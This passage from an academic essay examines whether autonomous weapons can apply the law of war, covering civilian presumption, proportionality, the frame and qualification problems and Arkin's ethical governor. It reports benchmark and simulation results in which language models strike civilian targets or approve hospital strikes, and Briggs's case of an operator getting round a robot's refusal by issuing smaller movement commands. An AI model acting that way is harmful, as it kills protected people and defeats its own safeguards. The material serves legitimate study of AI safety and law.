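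2. It causes that harm directly, which the guidance takes to mean in one causal step, or it is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
3. Its purpose is to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another.

A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does not. If the militia uses the farmer's call to ambush the lorries he has just seen, the call is part of a specific operation and probably counts. If the militia instead writes down his reports for a month and then uses them to choose a road for a bomb, that could be one causal step or several, depending on how finely someone divides the sequence.

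Specialists disagree about the criteria as well as their application. The guidance counts planting or detonating a roadside bomb as direct participation, but treats assembling one in a workshop as too remote from the harm. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) that the bomb maker also takes a direct part. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, objected in *Opportunity Lost* (2010) to how the guidance treats armed groups. Under the guidance, an army may attack members with a continuous combat role at any time, but a man who only cooks for the group remains a civilian, even though a cook in a regular army is a lawful target. The debate over causation now includes civilians who use AI in cyber operations, the subject of *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law and the Challenge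 of AI-Mediated Civilian Cyber Operations* (2026).

Two robots with identical cameras, maps and intelligence could therefore both apply their constraints correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the bomb maker, because one army follows the Red Cross and the other follows Schmitt.

### A presumption that depends on noticing doubt

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, which makes the problem somewhat easier. This presumption resembles Arkin's default, since the robot doesn't have to determine who is a fighter as long as it detects that a person's status is in doubt.

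A programmer who copied the article literally would write

$$\text{civilian} \leftarrow \text{doubt}$$

Under the closed-world assumption, that rule protects nobody unless some component posts "doubt". A better version presumes that a person is a civilian unless the program has proved that he is a combatant:

$$\text{civilian} \leftarrow \text{not combatant}$$

Missing evidence now counts in his favour, but the program still needs a test for when it has proved that he is a combatant. If a certainty score of 0.96 passes that test, the program treats his status as beyond doubt, even if a cautious officer would have plenty of doubt.

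States have not agreed on how much doubt triggers the presumption, so a programmer has to choose one standard and turn it into a test. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after assessing the available information, and that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but in 2023 its Defense Department revised its law-of-war manual to require commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

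Certainty scores also don't measure doubt about whether a legal term applies. The robot may be 99.9% certain that the farmer telephoned the militia while lawyers remain divided on whether the call was direct participation. The Red Cross guidance extends the presumption to this legal doubt, so a robot that followed it would need to measure how unsettled the term is in each case. It could perhaps run the case through several differently trained models and treat disagreement between them as doubt, but this would miss cases in which they all made the same mistake.

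### Excessive harm to civilians

An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm is "excessive" relative to the military advantage. Georgetown Law's *Introduction to IHL Series* (2026) contrasts this demanding legal test with news reports, which often use "disproportionate" as a loose synonym for "unjustified". Anyone applying the test has to account for infrastructure that serves both soldiers and civilians, predict long-term effects, and judge the commander on what he knew before the strike.

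Deaths and military advantage also have no common unit. Suppose designers rate advantage $A$ on a scale from one to five and count expected deaths $H$ as excessive when

$$H > kA$$

For an attack with 15 expected deaths and an advantage of 3, a $k$ of 4 gives a limit of 12 deaths and forbids the attack, while a $k$ of 6 gives a limit of 18 and allows it. The law doesn't specify $k$ or give any reason to think the limit should rise linearly with the advantage, so Arkin's group had to make up the values in its table.

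A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes prosecutor in The Hague had the same problem. It reported in 2000 that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would be unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It also listed questions to settle before weighing the two, such as what to include in the totals, over what area and period to measure them, and how much danger an attacker must accept for his own troops to spare civilians.

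Geairon (2026), writing about AI planning tools in cities, reads the law as requiring an attacker to anticipate foreseeable harm that is indirect, cumulative or systemic. If a strike on a power station kills nobody directly but cuts power to a hospital, the patients who die the following week may therefore count. Designers have to decide what counts as "expected harm" before a machine can calculate it.

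One response is that nobody should try to calculate proportionality. *The Erosion of Humane Judgement in Targeting* (2026), which traces the quantifying of targets back to the Vietnam War, argues that heavy reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgement that a lawful decision needs. But a critic can inspect a number more easily than an officer's sense that a strike "felt acceptable". Human judgement is also not a very stable standard. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues gave proportionality cases to military officers and academic experts, who disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths a target could justify.

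### Rules for applying rules

Lawyers could try to remove these uncertainties by adding definitions. Immanuel Kant explained in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) why they would never finish. Telling whether a case falls under a rule takes judgement. If someone writes a second rule for telling this, it takes judgement to apply that one too, and the same goes for a third. For surrender, the sequence might begin like this:

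1. Do not attack anyone who is surrendering.
2. A person is surrendering if he clearly expresses an intention to stop fighting.
3. An expression is clear if a reasonable soldier would understand it.

The next rule would have to define a reasonable soldier. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can sharpen with practice and examples but cannot acquire from instructions. He observed that a doctor or judge may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them.

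The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found the same limit in ordinary legislation. His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this uncertainty the "open texture" of general terms. He argued that rules of interpretation can reduce it but can't remove it, because they also use general terms. It arises partly because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want done in the cases they didn't foresee.

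If Hart is right, such a case has no pre-existing correct answer, so the official who decides it is making a choice. A robot that classifies the farmer's month of telephone calls would be making that choice on behalf of the army that sent it.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises the problem even for arithmetic. A pupil learns to add two and writes the series correctly up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is going on in the same way. All his earlier answers fit both the teacher's rule and his own. The teacher can offer an interpretation of the rule, but the pupil can misapply that too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in how they act within a shared practice of training and correction.

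Arkin's closed-world rule can forbid an action only after something has determined which situations the constraint set $C$ covers, and the regress arises here too. Designers could write that $C$ applies only during active hostilities. Suppose that after a ceasefire both sides still fire a few mortar rounds every night. The designers might add that hostilities are active if there have been more than ten incidents in 24 hours. Then someone has to decide whether a shot at a stray dog counts as an incident, or a mine that explodes a month after a soldier buried it. A further default, such as "hold fire if it is unclear whether the constraints apply", makes the robot more cautious but works only if the robot detects that the matter is unclear.

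A computer avoids this regress because it eventually runs a test that needs no interpretation, such as whether a counter exceeds ten, and stops. Kant's argument implies that the written rules alone cannot guarantee that the counter matches the phrase "active hostilities". The programmers made that match using their own judgement about the cases they had in mind.

### Can anyone write the rules down?

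Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, built programs that retrieve relevant precedents in engineering ethics. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006), he identified four difficulties with abstract ethical rules. People usually state the rules very abstractly. The conditions in them are imprecise and can mean different things in different contexts. The actions they prescribe are often vague, so someone may know that a rule applies without knowing what to do. Several rules may also apply to one case and conflict. McLaren's program SIROCCO therefore suggested principles and past cases but left the conclusion to a human.

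All four difficulties occur in the law of war. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, gives the example of an article requiring "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in naval and air operations. The article could restrict a great deal or hardly anything, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman adds that rules rarely apply one at a time. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, but a reader would not learn that from the sentence itself. Civilian vehicles carrying wounded fighters are a more troubling case. They do the work that the red cross and red crescent exist to protect, but without one of those emblems they lack its protection, and rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack them.

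In *Is the Concept of an Ethical Governor Philosophically Sound?* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias disputed that a device does anything ethical when it enforces the law of war and the rules of engagement, because moral deliberation includes the ability to question the rules. A governor that finds an obligation true and every prohibition false cannot then conclude that the order is wrong. Arkin could fairly answer that he promised only a bounded morality, but Matthias's objection still limits what "ethical" can mean in the governor's name.

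In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make the broader claim that nobody can codify morality. They define codifiability as the thesis that universal rules could capture the true moral theory in a form that a morally uninformed person could competently apply in any situation. Like many moral philosophers, they reject this thesis, and they infer that a machine limited to following rules can't replicate human moral judgement. The constraint interpreter in Arkin's design is in the position of the morally uninformed person, because it has only the rules and the assertions on the blackboard.

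Their argument is weaker against a machine that learns from examples, which need not work from a list of rules. They also recognised that the argument depends on machines making more moral mistakes than people, and they offered a second argument that would hold even if machines made none. On that view, a machine cannot kill for the right reasons because it cannot act for reasons at all. Its killing would be objectionable even if it applied the law perfectly, so this second argument does not address whether the machine can apply the terms.

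### How far the replies go

Arkin cited McLaren's four difficulties and replied that the rules of the battlefield are more precise than those of everyday or professional ethics. States have written them down, and rules of engagement often give more detail on zones, targets and weapons. This is a good answer for terms that a commander has the authority to define. If he orders the robot to engage only tanks of two named models, his specification settles what the order covers.

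He has no such authority over "surrender", "civilian" or "excessive". Those terms belong to the law that restrains him, and if his definition of surrender is too narrow, the law still protects a man who has surrendered. The army can therefore define the terms in obligations about as precisely as it likes, but the key terms in prohibitions stay as open to interpretation as the treaties left them. This is a problem because the design's safety depends on its prohibitions once an obligation is true.

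The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh offers a bolder defence in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), arguing that the rule of law requires automation. Law is meant to be applied impartially, he argues, but human officials are biased, impulsive and easily exhausted. Programmers can work at leisure, far from the fighting, while colleagues and critics check what they write. He also argues that institutions divide moral labour. Police don't write laws, judges don't gather evidence, and a private doesn't need a general's understanding of the war. So a robot would only have to do its own part of the job as well as the fallible person it replaces.

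MacIntosh anticipates the objection that law consists of argument over ambiguous rules. He imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the interpretations the parties propose, searches past cases for statements that support its pick, and presents them as an argument. Readers who didn't know how the machine had produced the verdict might find it perfectly plausible. He writes that machines can produce good enough law, partly because "good enough is all that law ever is".

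Dividing the labour between commander and robot reduces what the robot has to interpret. In an earlier draft, *Firing, Forgetting* (2014), MacIntosh has the person who activates a weapon consider beforehand whether its use is likely to respect distinction and proportionality. If a commander judges that a strike on a bridge would be proportionate at three in the morning, the robot only has to identify the bridge and check the time. But a commander can't judge a surrender in advance, because it happens after the weapon is activated. A private at a checkpoint has to decide for himself whether a man is surrendering, and a robot that replaced him would have to make the same decision.

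Choosing at random among plausible readings conflicts with Article 50. If one plausible reading makes the farmer a civilian and another makes him a participant, his status is in doubt, and the law requires the attacker to treat him as protected. MacIntosh's imaginary judge could flip a coin because the dispute before it needed an answer and the law favoured neither side, but a weapon can always refrain from firing.

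MacIntosh also suggests that programmers could give a machine rules for finding rules, much as a constitution limits which statutes a legislature may pass. These would help the machine decide which rules are valid, but they don't solve Kant's problem, because the machine must still decide whether a valid rule against attacking people who surrender covers the man on the ground. MacIntosh accepts that fully understanding law includes recognising when to break it, which is close to what Matthias thought the governor lacked.

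The strongest reply to the philosophical argument is that human beings face the same regress. No soldier has an infinite list of rules for applying rules, yet soldiers usually recognise a surrender. The regress therefore can't show that applying a rule is impossible, for people or for machines. Hart himself thought that most cases fall in the settled core of a rule, and Kant and Wittgenstein both said that people learn to judge from examples and training, which a learning machine also gets.

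The reply doesn't establish that any particular machine has learned the right thing. Schieman considers a machine trained on lawful conduct in war that has no explicit representation of the law. He has some sympathy for the idea that only compliance matters, but he warns that the machine may learn something that closely resembles the ban on targeting civilians but isn't the same. Wittgenstein's pupil likewise seemed to have learned the right rule until he reached 1,000. Someone has to test whether the machine's rule differs from the legal rule, preferably on cases well beyond those the machine learned from.

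### Language models and described cases

Researchers have begun to run such tests on large language models. The models receive the facts in writing, which removes most recognition errors. The tests vary widely in how much legal interpretation they require.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, averaging 95.4% correct across the categories, and Mistral 7B averaged 81.1%. One question describes an attack that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties, for a military advantage that intelligence estimates as "significant". The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without assessing whether 15 casualties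 are excessive. A high score is evidence that the model has learned the wording of the rules, which is a necessary first step.

*From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tested whether eight models would refuse requests that explicitly violated the law of war and so left little to interpret. A standard safety instruction improved the explanations most models gave when they refused, but requests in technical language or for computer code still exposed weaknesses.

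Models can also break a rule whose application is obvious. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In each, six fictional nations, all controlled by the same model, chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The options included strikes on targets with labels such as "Civilian Hospital" and "Refugee Camp". At least one nation struck a civilian target in 16.7% of the runs with Gemini-2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with LLaMA-3.1. Strikes on dual-use targets, such as power facilities and railway stations, were far more common, averaging about 15 to 17 per run. Their legality depends on proportionality, so Drinkall classes them as a grey zone rather than as violations.

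These were older, general-purpose models playing governments in a crisis, so the results don't give an error rate for a targeting system. But GPT-4o was also one of the two top scorers in the multiple-choice test, which shows that a model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still not act on it.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of Condition 3. It contains 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and nine models each drafted a plan for every scenario. Many of the scenarios contain a legal problem, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Military lawyers broke the relevant law down into checklists, which three models used to judge whether each plan complied.

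| Model | Legally constrained decisions that complied | Applicable constraints that the model mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The large commercial models tended to err in borderline cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when a plan had several competing aims. The smallest models often approved direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Across the nine models, those that mentioned a larger share of the constraints tended to comply more often, so the WARBENCH team attribute most violations to overlooking a constraint rather than knowingly ignoring one. Five of the models could reason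 before answering, and asking them to do so raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

The small models matter because a robot that loses its radio link has to rely on a model that fits on board. In WARBENCH, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5% when it was compressed to run on more limited hardware.

The scores warrant some caution because three of the tested models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also served as judges. The tests also date from January and February 2026, so they probably understate what newer models can do. More generally, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that tests in controlled, static settings reveal little about military operations, where the model, its data, its operators and the pace of decisions affect the outcome.

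WARBENCH tested models on descriptions with parts deleted, and the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the text on terrain and nearby civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers. If two reports contradicted each other, they tended to pick one and disregard the other. Article 50's presumption of civilian status requires more caution in both cases, because a missing report and a contradicted one are both grounds for doubt.

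A smaller experiment measured how much the lawyers' checklists contributed. Five models judged the legality of plans in 27 scenarios, first with the checklists and then with only their own reading of the law. Their verdicts matched those of human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without, a difference of about five scenarios in 27. They wrongly judged 6.2% of the lawful plans unlawful with the checklists and 20.0% without.

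This gives some support to MacIntosh's division of labour, because the models did much better once lawyers had broken "excessive" into narrower questions based on past cases. But the lawyers wrote those questions for known scenarios. A robot in the field would have to use a checklist that its lawyers wrote before they knew what situations it would face, and the 71.1% is probably the better guide to how it would perform when the checklist doesn't fit.

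## Exceptions and effects that the rules do not list

Condition 4 requires the constraints to list every exception that would make an attack wrong and every effect of the attack that matters. AI researchers had trouble with both long before anyone built an ethical governor. They call the difficulty with exceptions the *qualification problem* and the difficulty with effects the *frame problem*.

### No list of exceptions is complete

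The computer scientist John McCarthy explained the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980) using the example of a rowing boat. Suppose a program has the rule that people can use a boat to cross a river. The rule fails if the oars are missing, if a rowlock is broken, or if the oars don't fit the rowlocks. A programmer can add each of these as a condition, but someone can always think of another. Each added condition also makes the rule harder to use, because the program has to confirm all of them before it can conclude that anyone can cross.

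McCarthy's remedy was to let the program jump to a conclusion. The rule becomes "a boat can cross the river unless something is wrong", and the program assumes that nothing is wrong unless its facts imply otherwise. McCarthy used his own formalism, but negation as failure gives much the same result here:

$$\text{cross} \leftarrow \text{boat} \wedge \text{not abnormal}$$

Separate rules then classify missing oars and other exceptions as abnormal. If a programmer later thinks of a new exception, she can add one line without changing the main rule. Classical logic can't express a rule with open-ended exceptions, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion.

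McCarthy said that such conclusions are conjectures, which assume that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. He noted that a program might carry out its plan immediately or first look for more facts that could require changing it.

Arkin's governor has a similar structure. An obligation to engage enemy convoys applies unless a prohibition blocks the attack. Let $E_1, \dots, E_k$ be the exceptions that the programmers have written down. If the attack falls under the obligation and passes the other checks, the governor in effect reasons from

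$$\text{hold fire} \leftrightarrow E_1 \vee \dots \vee E_k$$

Suppose an enemy convoy is carrying soldiers captured from the robot's own side, as happened on 12 September 1944, when the American submarine *Sealion* torpedoed the Japanese transport *Rakuyō Maru*. The ship was carrying about 1,300 British and Australian prisoners of war, and most of them died. The submarine's crew didn't know about the prisoners, but in the robot's case an accurate intelligence report has put "prisoners aboard" on its blackboard. The programmers wrote exceptions for hospitals, landmarks and surrender, but none for prisoners. If the collateral damage estimator counts only civilians, it also leaves out the captured soldiers, and the governor permits the attack even though no fact is missing, false or misread.

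Explicit negation and a third truth value don't help here. With explicit negation, the robot has to prove that each of $E_1, \dots, E_k$ is false, which it can do even when an unlisted exception applies. With a third value, it can mark a statement as unknown only if some constraint contains that statement. Similarly, a nurse can notice that the allergy field on a patient's chart is blank, but if the form had no allergy field, the chart would look complete even though nobody had recorded the patient's allergies.

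Designers could add a catch-all condition, such as "there is no other reason to hold fire", and require the robot to prove it. But nothing on the blackboard could prove that, so the robot would never fire. If someone then wrote a test for the condition, the test would be a list of reasons, which could also omit prisoners. In practice, designers find a missing exception when a person recognizes that an outcome is wrong, in a simulation or after a real attack.

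### What an action changes

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. In its original, narrow form, it is the problem of writing down what actions do *not* change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If a program paints an object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, it should conclude that the object in the garden is blue. In classical logic it can conclude only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving the object changed its colour.

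A programmer can add sentences, called frame axioms, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But $M$ actions and $N$ properties require almost $MN$ of these axioms, so a robot with 20 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 10,000.

The obvious shortcut is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common-sense law of inertia, and it took them years to formalise. The natural approach was to have the program look only for histories with as few exceptions to inertia as possible, but in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple case where this fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The program should conclude that the man dies. Instead it finds two possible histories, one in which he dies and one in which the gun becomes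 unloaded during the wait and he survives.

Logicians have since found good solutions. Reiter, who had introduced the closed-world assumption, later proposed one that uses a formula like this for each property $P$:

$$P_{\text{after}} \leftrightarrow (\text{action causes } P) \vee (P_{\text{before}} \wedge \text{action does not cause } \neg P)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved. But the solution assumes that the listed causes of change are the only ones. Suppose a bridge also carries the water main for a nearby town, and the programmers listed the effects of a strike on traffic and on people near the bridge but overlooked the pipe. The formula then implies that the town still has water after the bridge collapses.

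The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned whether inertia is a safe assumption. The argument for it is that most things stay the same when someone acts, which is plausible for painting a chair. But detonating a bomb in a room changes most properties of most objects there, so the assumption is least reliable for the kind of action the governor has to judge.

### The bomb on the wagon

Philosophers use "frame problem" for the broader question of how a reasoner can find the consequences that matter without examining all the ones that don't. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* with three imaginary robots. R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 has in its memory the fact that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it doesn't infer that the bomb will come out too.

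The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, but the bomb explodes after R1D1 has started a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The designers then build R2D1, which separates relevant implications from irrelevant ones. The bomb explodes again while R2D1 is outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

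Like R1, an armed robot might fail to infer an effect that follows from facts it already has, and fire. Or it might still be calculating when the people it was supposed to protect die.

Programmers could try to specify which facts are relevant to each task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, for instance, the uncovered shelf matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard but not if it is making tea. The robot would still have to recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this depends on picking out relevant features, which itself requires a broader context, and so leads to a regress much like Kant's.

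McDermott replied that people overlook consequences too, as any novice chess player can confirm, so a machine need not be perfect. Fodor answered that this leaves open what the machine should consider and what it should ignore. McDermott's reply works fairly well in narrow domains such as chess, where designers know all the potentially relevant facts in advance. Arkin's bounded morality limits the verdicts the robot has to reach, but it doesn't limit the effects of an explosion in the same way, since the people who lose their water may live well outside the kill zone.

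Dennett's robots reason by deriving one sentence from another. A current language model works differently, and would almost certainly point out the bomb on the wagon without proving anything about the walls. The problem for such models is how often they miss something relevant. In the WARBENCH tests, even the best model left out almost one in ten of the legal constraints that applied.

### The wrong can tower

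In a 2012 thought experiment, Briggs reduced the problem to a robot with a single rule. The robot is in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours and has a record of who owns each tower. The rule forbids it to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. Briggs chose a trivial rule so that the ethical reasoner would be perfect and any wrongful act would have to come from the robot's inputs.

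The red tower belongs to someone who isn't there. When the operator orders the robot to knock it down, the robot refuses. The operator then uses basic movement commands to place the robot in front of the tower and orders it to go straight. The robot drives into the tower. It had no rule for inferring that going straight would knock the tower down, so its ethical reasoner did not forbid the command.

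The missing rule is easy to write, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. Each case needs another inference rule, and perhaps better perception. The number of rules grows quickly if the robot can also throw things or move towers. Even if programmers supplied all the rules, the robot would face R1D1's difficulty. Briggs imagines an enemy attacking a weapons platform while it computes millions of ways its operators might be misusing it.

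The same gap exists in Arkin's formalism, because the governor examines only actions in $P_{\text{lethal}}$ and counts every nonlethal response as permissible. The designers have to sort the robot's actions into lethal and nonlethal ones beforehand, and the default prohibition covers only those they have recognised as lethal. "Drive forward" seems nonlethal, unlike "fire the missile", but a heavy armoured robot that drives through the wall of a house may kill the family sheltering inside without the governor ever checking the action.

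Briggs discusses two parts of Arkin's design that might help. One lets a human operator override the governor after entering credentials, which the system keeps for later review. Arkin intended it for cases where the governor misjudges an action, and Briggs thinks it would also help when a robot is stuck calculating. The override would get the robot moving, but by leaving the decision to the operator, who in the can-tower case gives the harmful order.

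The other is the "guilt" variable, which Briggs suggests reading as a measure of the robot's trust in its own ethical competence. A robot that has caused unexpected harm becomes more cautious without having to work out which rule or inference failed. This suits unlisted exceptions and effects rather well, since the robot couldn't have identified them, but it helps only after something has gone wrong.

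Operators may also give the robot false information, and a robot that believes everything it hears is easy to mislead. If it instead stops believing any operator who gives a forbidden order, it becomes useless as soon as somebody gives one by mistake. Briggs concludes that the robot needs some ability to infer what its operators believe and intend. He suggests that the robot could state the effect of a doubtful command so that an honest operator could withdraw it, but it would first have to infer that effect.

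### Permitted actions in an unethical sequence

The governor that Arkin and colleagues built evaluates each lethal response separately. Arkin acknowledged in his 2007 report that individually harmless actions might combine into an unethical sequence, and he left the problem to future work.

Suppose a town's only hospital is across a river, and enemy convoys use all three bridges. Each strike would kill nobody nearby. Ambulances can still use the third bridge after two strikes, but they can't reach the hospital after the third. If the collateral damage estimator counts only casualties and damage from the blast, the governor permits all three strikes. An estimator that kept track of routes to the hospital would detect the problem when assessing the third strike.

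Harm can also build up across attacks that each comply with the rules. Suppose the limit for a certain type of target is five expected civilian deaths, and the robot makes thirty attacks with four expected deaths each. Every attack is within the limit, but together they would be expected to kill 120 civilians. Whether that is excessive depends partly on what the thirty attacks achieved together, which no step of the algorithm evaluates. The guilt variable wouldn't increase, because the robot predicted the harm correctly.

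*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls systems "myopic" if they consider each decision independently, and contrasts them with systems that evaluate whole sequences of actions for their long-term effects. Designers could build a governor of the second kind, but the number of sequences grows very quickly.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to show how quickly the number of combinations grows. Ingredients that taste good separately, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, may taste bad together, so finding the best salad means considering combinations. With $n$ ingredients there are $2^n - 1$ possible salads. For 30 ingredients, a person who could imagine one salad per second would need about 34 years to consider them all.

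Actions combine in the same way, and their order can matter too. If a robot can perform each available action at most once, the number of plans it would have to compare is:

| Available actions | Plans if order does not matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion plans per second would need about 210 years for the last entry. This assumes that the world does not change during the computation and that the computer is given the correct outcome of every plan. A real robot would have to infer the outcomes. Stenseke notes that both exact and approximate inference are NP-hard in general Bayesian networks, a standard way to represent uncertain causes and effects. Roughly, this means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the cases get larger.

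Following a rule takes almost no time by comparison. A machine can look up "if X, do Y" in a table, and the lookup takes equally long however complicated the consequences are. But Stenseke points out that the machine acts rightly only if the situation is an X and Y is an appropriate response in every instance of X. Recognition and legal interpretation have to establish the first, and the second is close to Condition 4. The machine can therefore act both quickly and rightly only if the people who wrote the rule have already found its exceptions.

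A robot can do much better than these worst-case results by limiting how far ahead it looks. With 50 available actions, there are 2,500 ordered plans of one or two actions and 120,100 of up to three. A computer could check all of those, and with a good model of the town it would predict that the three strikes cut off the hospital. It would miss harm that takes four steps. Refusing to fire when unsure doesn't remove the need for such a limit. A robot that held its fire until it had examined every possible plan would never fire, so somebody has to decide which plans and effects it may ignore.

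### Programs that no algorithm can always judge

A computer could solve Stenseke's planning problems given enough time. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) constructed a moral choice that no algorithm can get right in every case, however long it runs. They begin with variants of the trolley problem in which failure is unsurprising. In one, a bystander shoots a woman to stop her from switching a trolley onto a track with workers on it, unaware that the switch has rusted and won't move. In the final version, by contrast, a right choice exists, all the information is available, and everything happens deterministically.

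An engineer delivers software that will control a railway switch. A robot suspects her of sabotage and has the full source code. The robot should detain her if some input would make the program send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise let her go. No algorithm always makes the right choice, and the proof has four steps.

1. Suppose an algorithm $A$ could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. This is the halting problem.
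2. Build a program $A'$ that takes a program $B$ as its input and uses $A$ to determine whether $B$ stops when it runs on its own code. If the answer is yes, $A'$ loops forever. If it is no, $A'$ stops. Now run $A'$ on its own code. If it stops, $A$ must have answered that it doesn't, and if it loops, $A$ must have answered that it stops. Either way $A$ is wrong, so no such algorithm exists.
3. Take any program $B$ and input $y$, and write switch software that does the following. When it receives a signal of length $n$, it simulates the first $n$ steps of $B$ on $y$. If $B$ stops within those steps, the software sends the train to the workers' track. Otherwise it keeps the train on the safe track.
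4. Some signal endangers the workers exactly when $B$ eventually stops on $y$. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The switch software never gets stuck in a loop, since it simulates only $n$ steps each time. Englert and colleagues included this feature to show that the difficulty remains even if the engineer guarantees that her program always finishes promptly. They also give a military version, in which drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot software, and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious.

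The theorem applies to a procedure that must give the right answer for every possible program. A robot can still judge many particular programs correctly, and Englert and colleagues leave open whether the hard cases are common or rare and artificial. A real controller also has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, though there are usually far too many states to search. The theorem also does not affect Arkin's constraint interpreter, which evaluates a finite formula and always finishes.

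The theorem is also much less of an obstacle for a robot that may decline to act. The drone could try longer and longer signals on the autopilot software. This search eventually finds a signal that triggers the harmful instruction if the software is malicious, but never ends if the software is safe. If the drone used force only after finding such a signal, and gave up after an hour, it would never kill anyone by mistaking safe software for malicious software. It would fail to detect some malicious software, but the default prohibition allows that kind of error.

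Declining to act works here because someone has written down the question the drone must answer, which is whether the software can ever execute a particular instruction. The drone can therefore detect that it has no answer yet. In the case of the convoy with prisoners aboard, no constraint required the robot to check for prisoners, so it had no grounds for declining to act.

Englert and colleagues worried that governments would use their result to excuse a robot's war crimes as provably unavoidable. They oppose developing lethal autonomous weapons at all. For intelligent machines in general, they recommend that the law require manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking such a proof is routine, even where no algorithm can always find one.

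## What proof, human confirmation and narrower missions can add

Englert and colleagues wanted manufacturers to prove that a machine's software meets its specification. Other researchers have tried to prove that a robot's moral verdicts follow from an ethical code. Designers and governments have also proposed having a person confirm the robot's decisions, or restricting its mission so tightly that few unforeseen situations can arise.

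### Acting only on a proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible. Its human overseers choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic. The robot then reasons from three sets of formulas. $\Phi_C$ is the translated code, $\Phi_D$ describes the place where the robot works, such as the floor plan of a hospital, and $\Omega$ contains general truths, for example about the order of events in time. The robot may perform an action $a$ only if these sets together prove that $a$ is permissible:

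$$\Phi_D \cup \Phi_C \cup \Omega \vdash \text{permissible}(a)$$

Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a program can pass every test and still fail on the next case. If the software can't reach a verdict, the robot pauses while people resolve the case.

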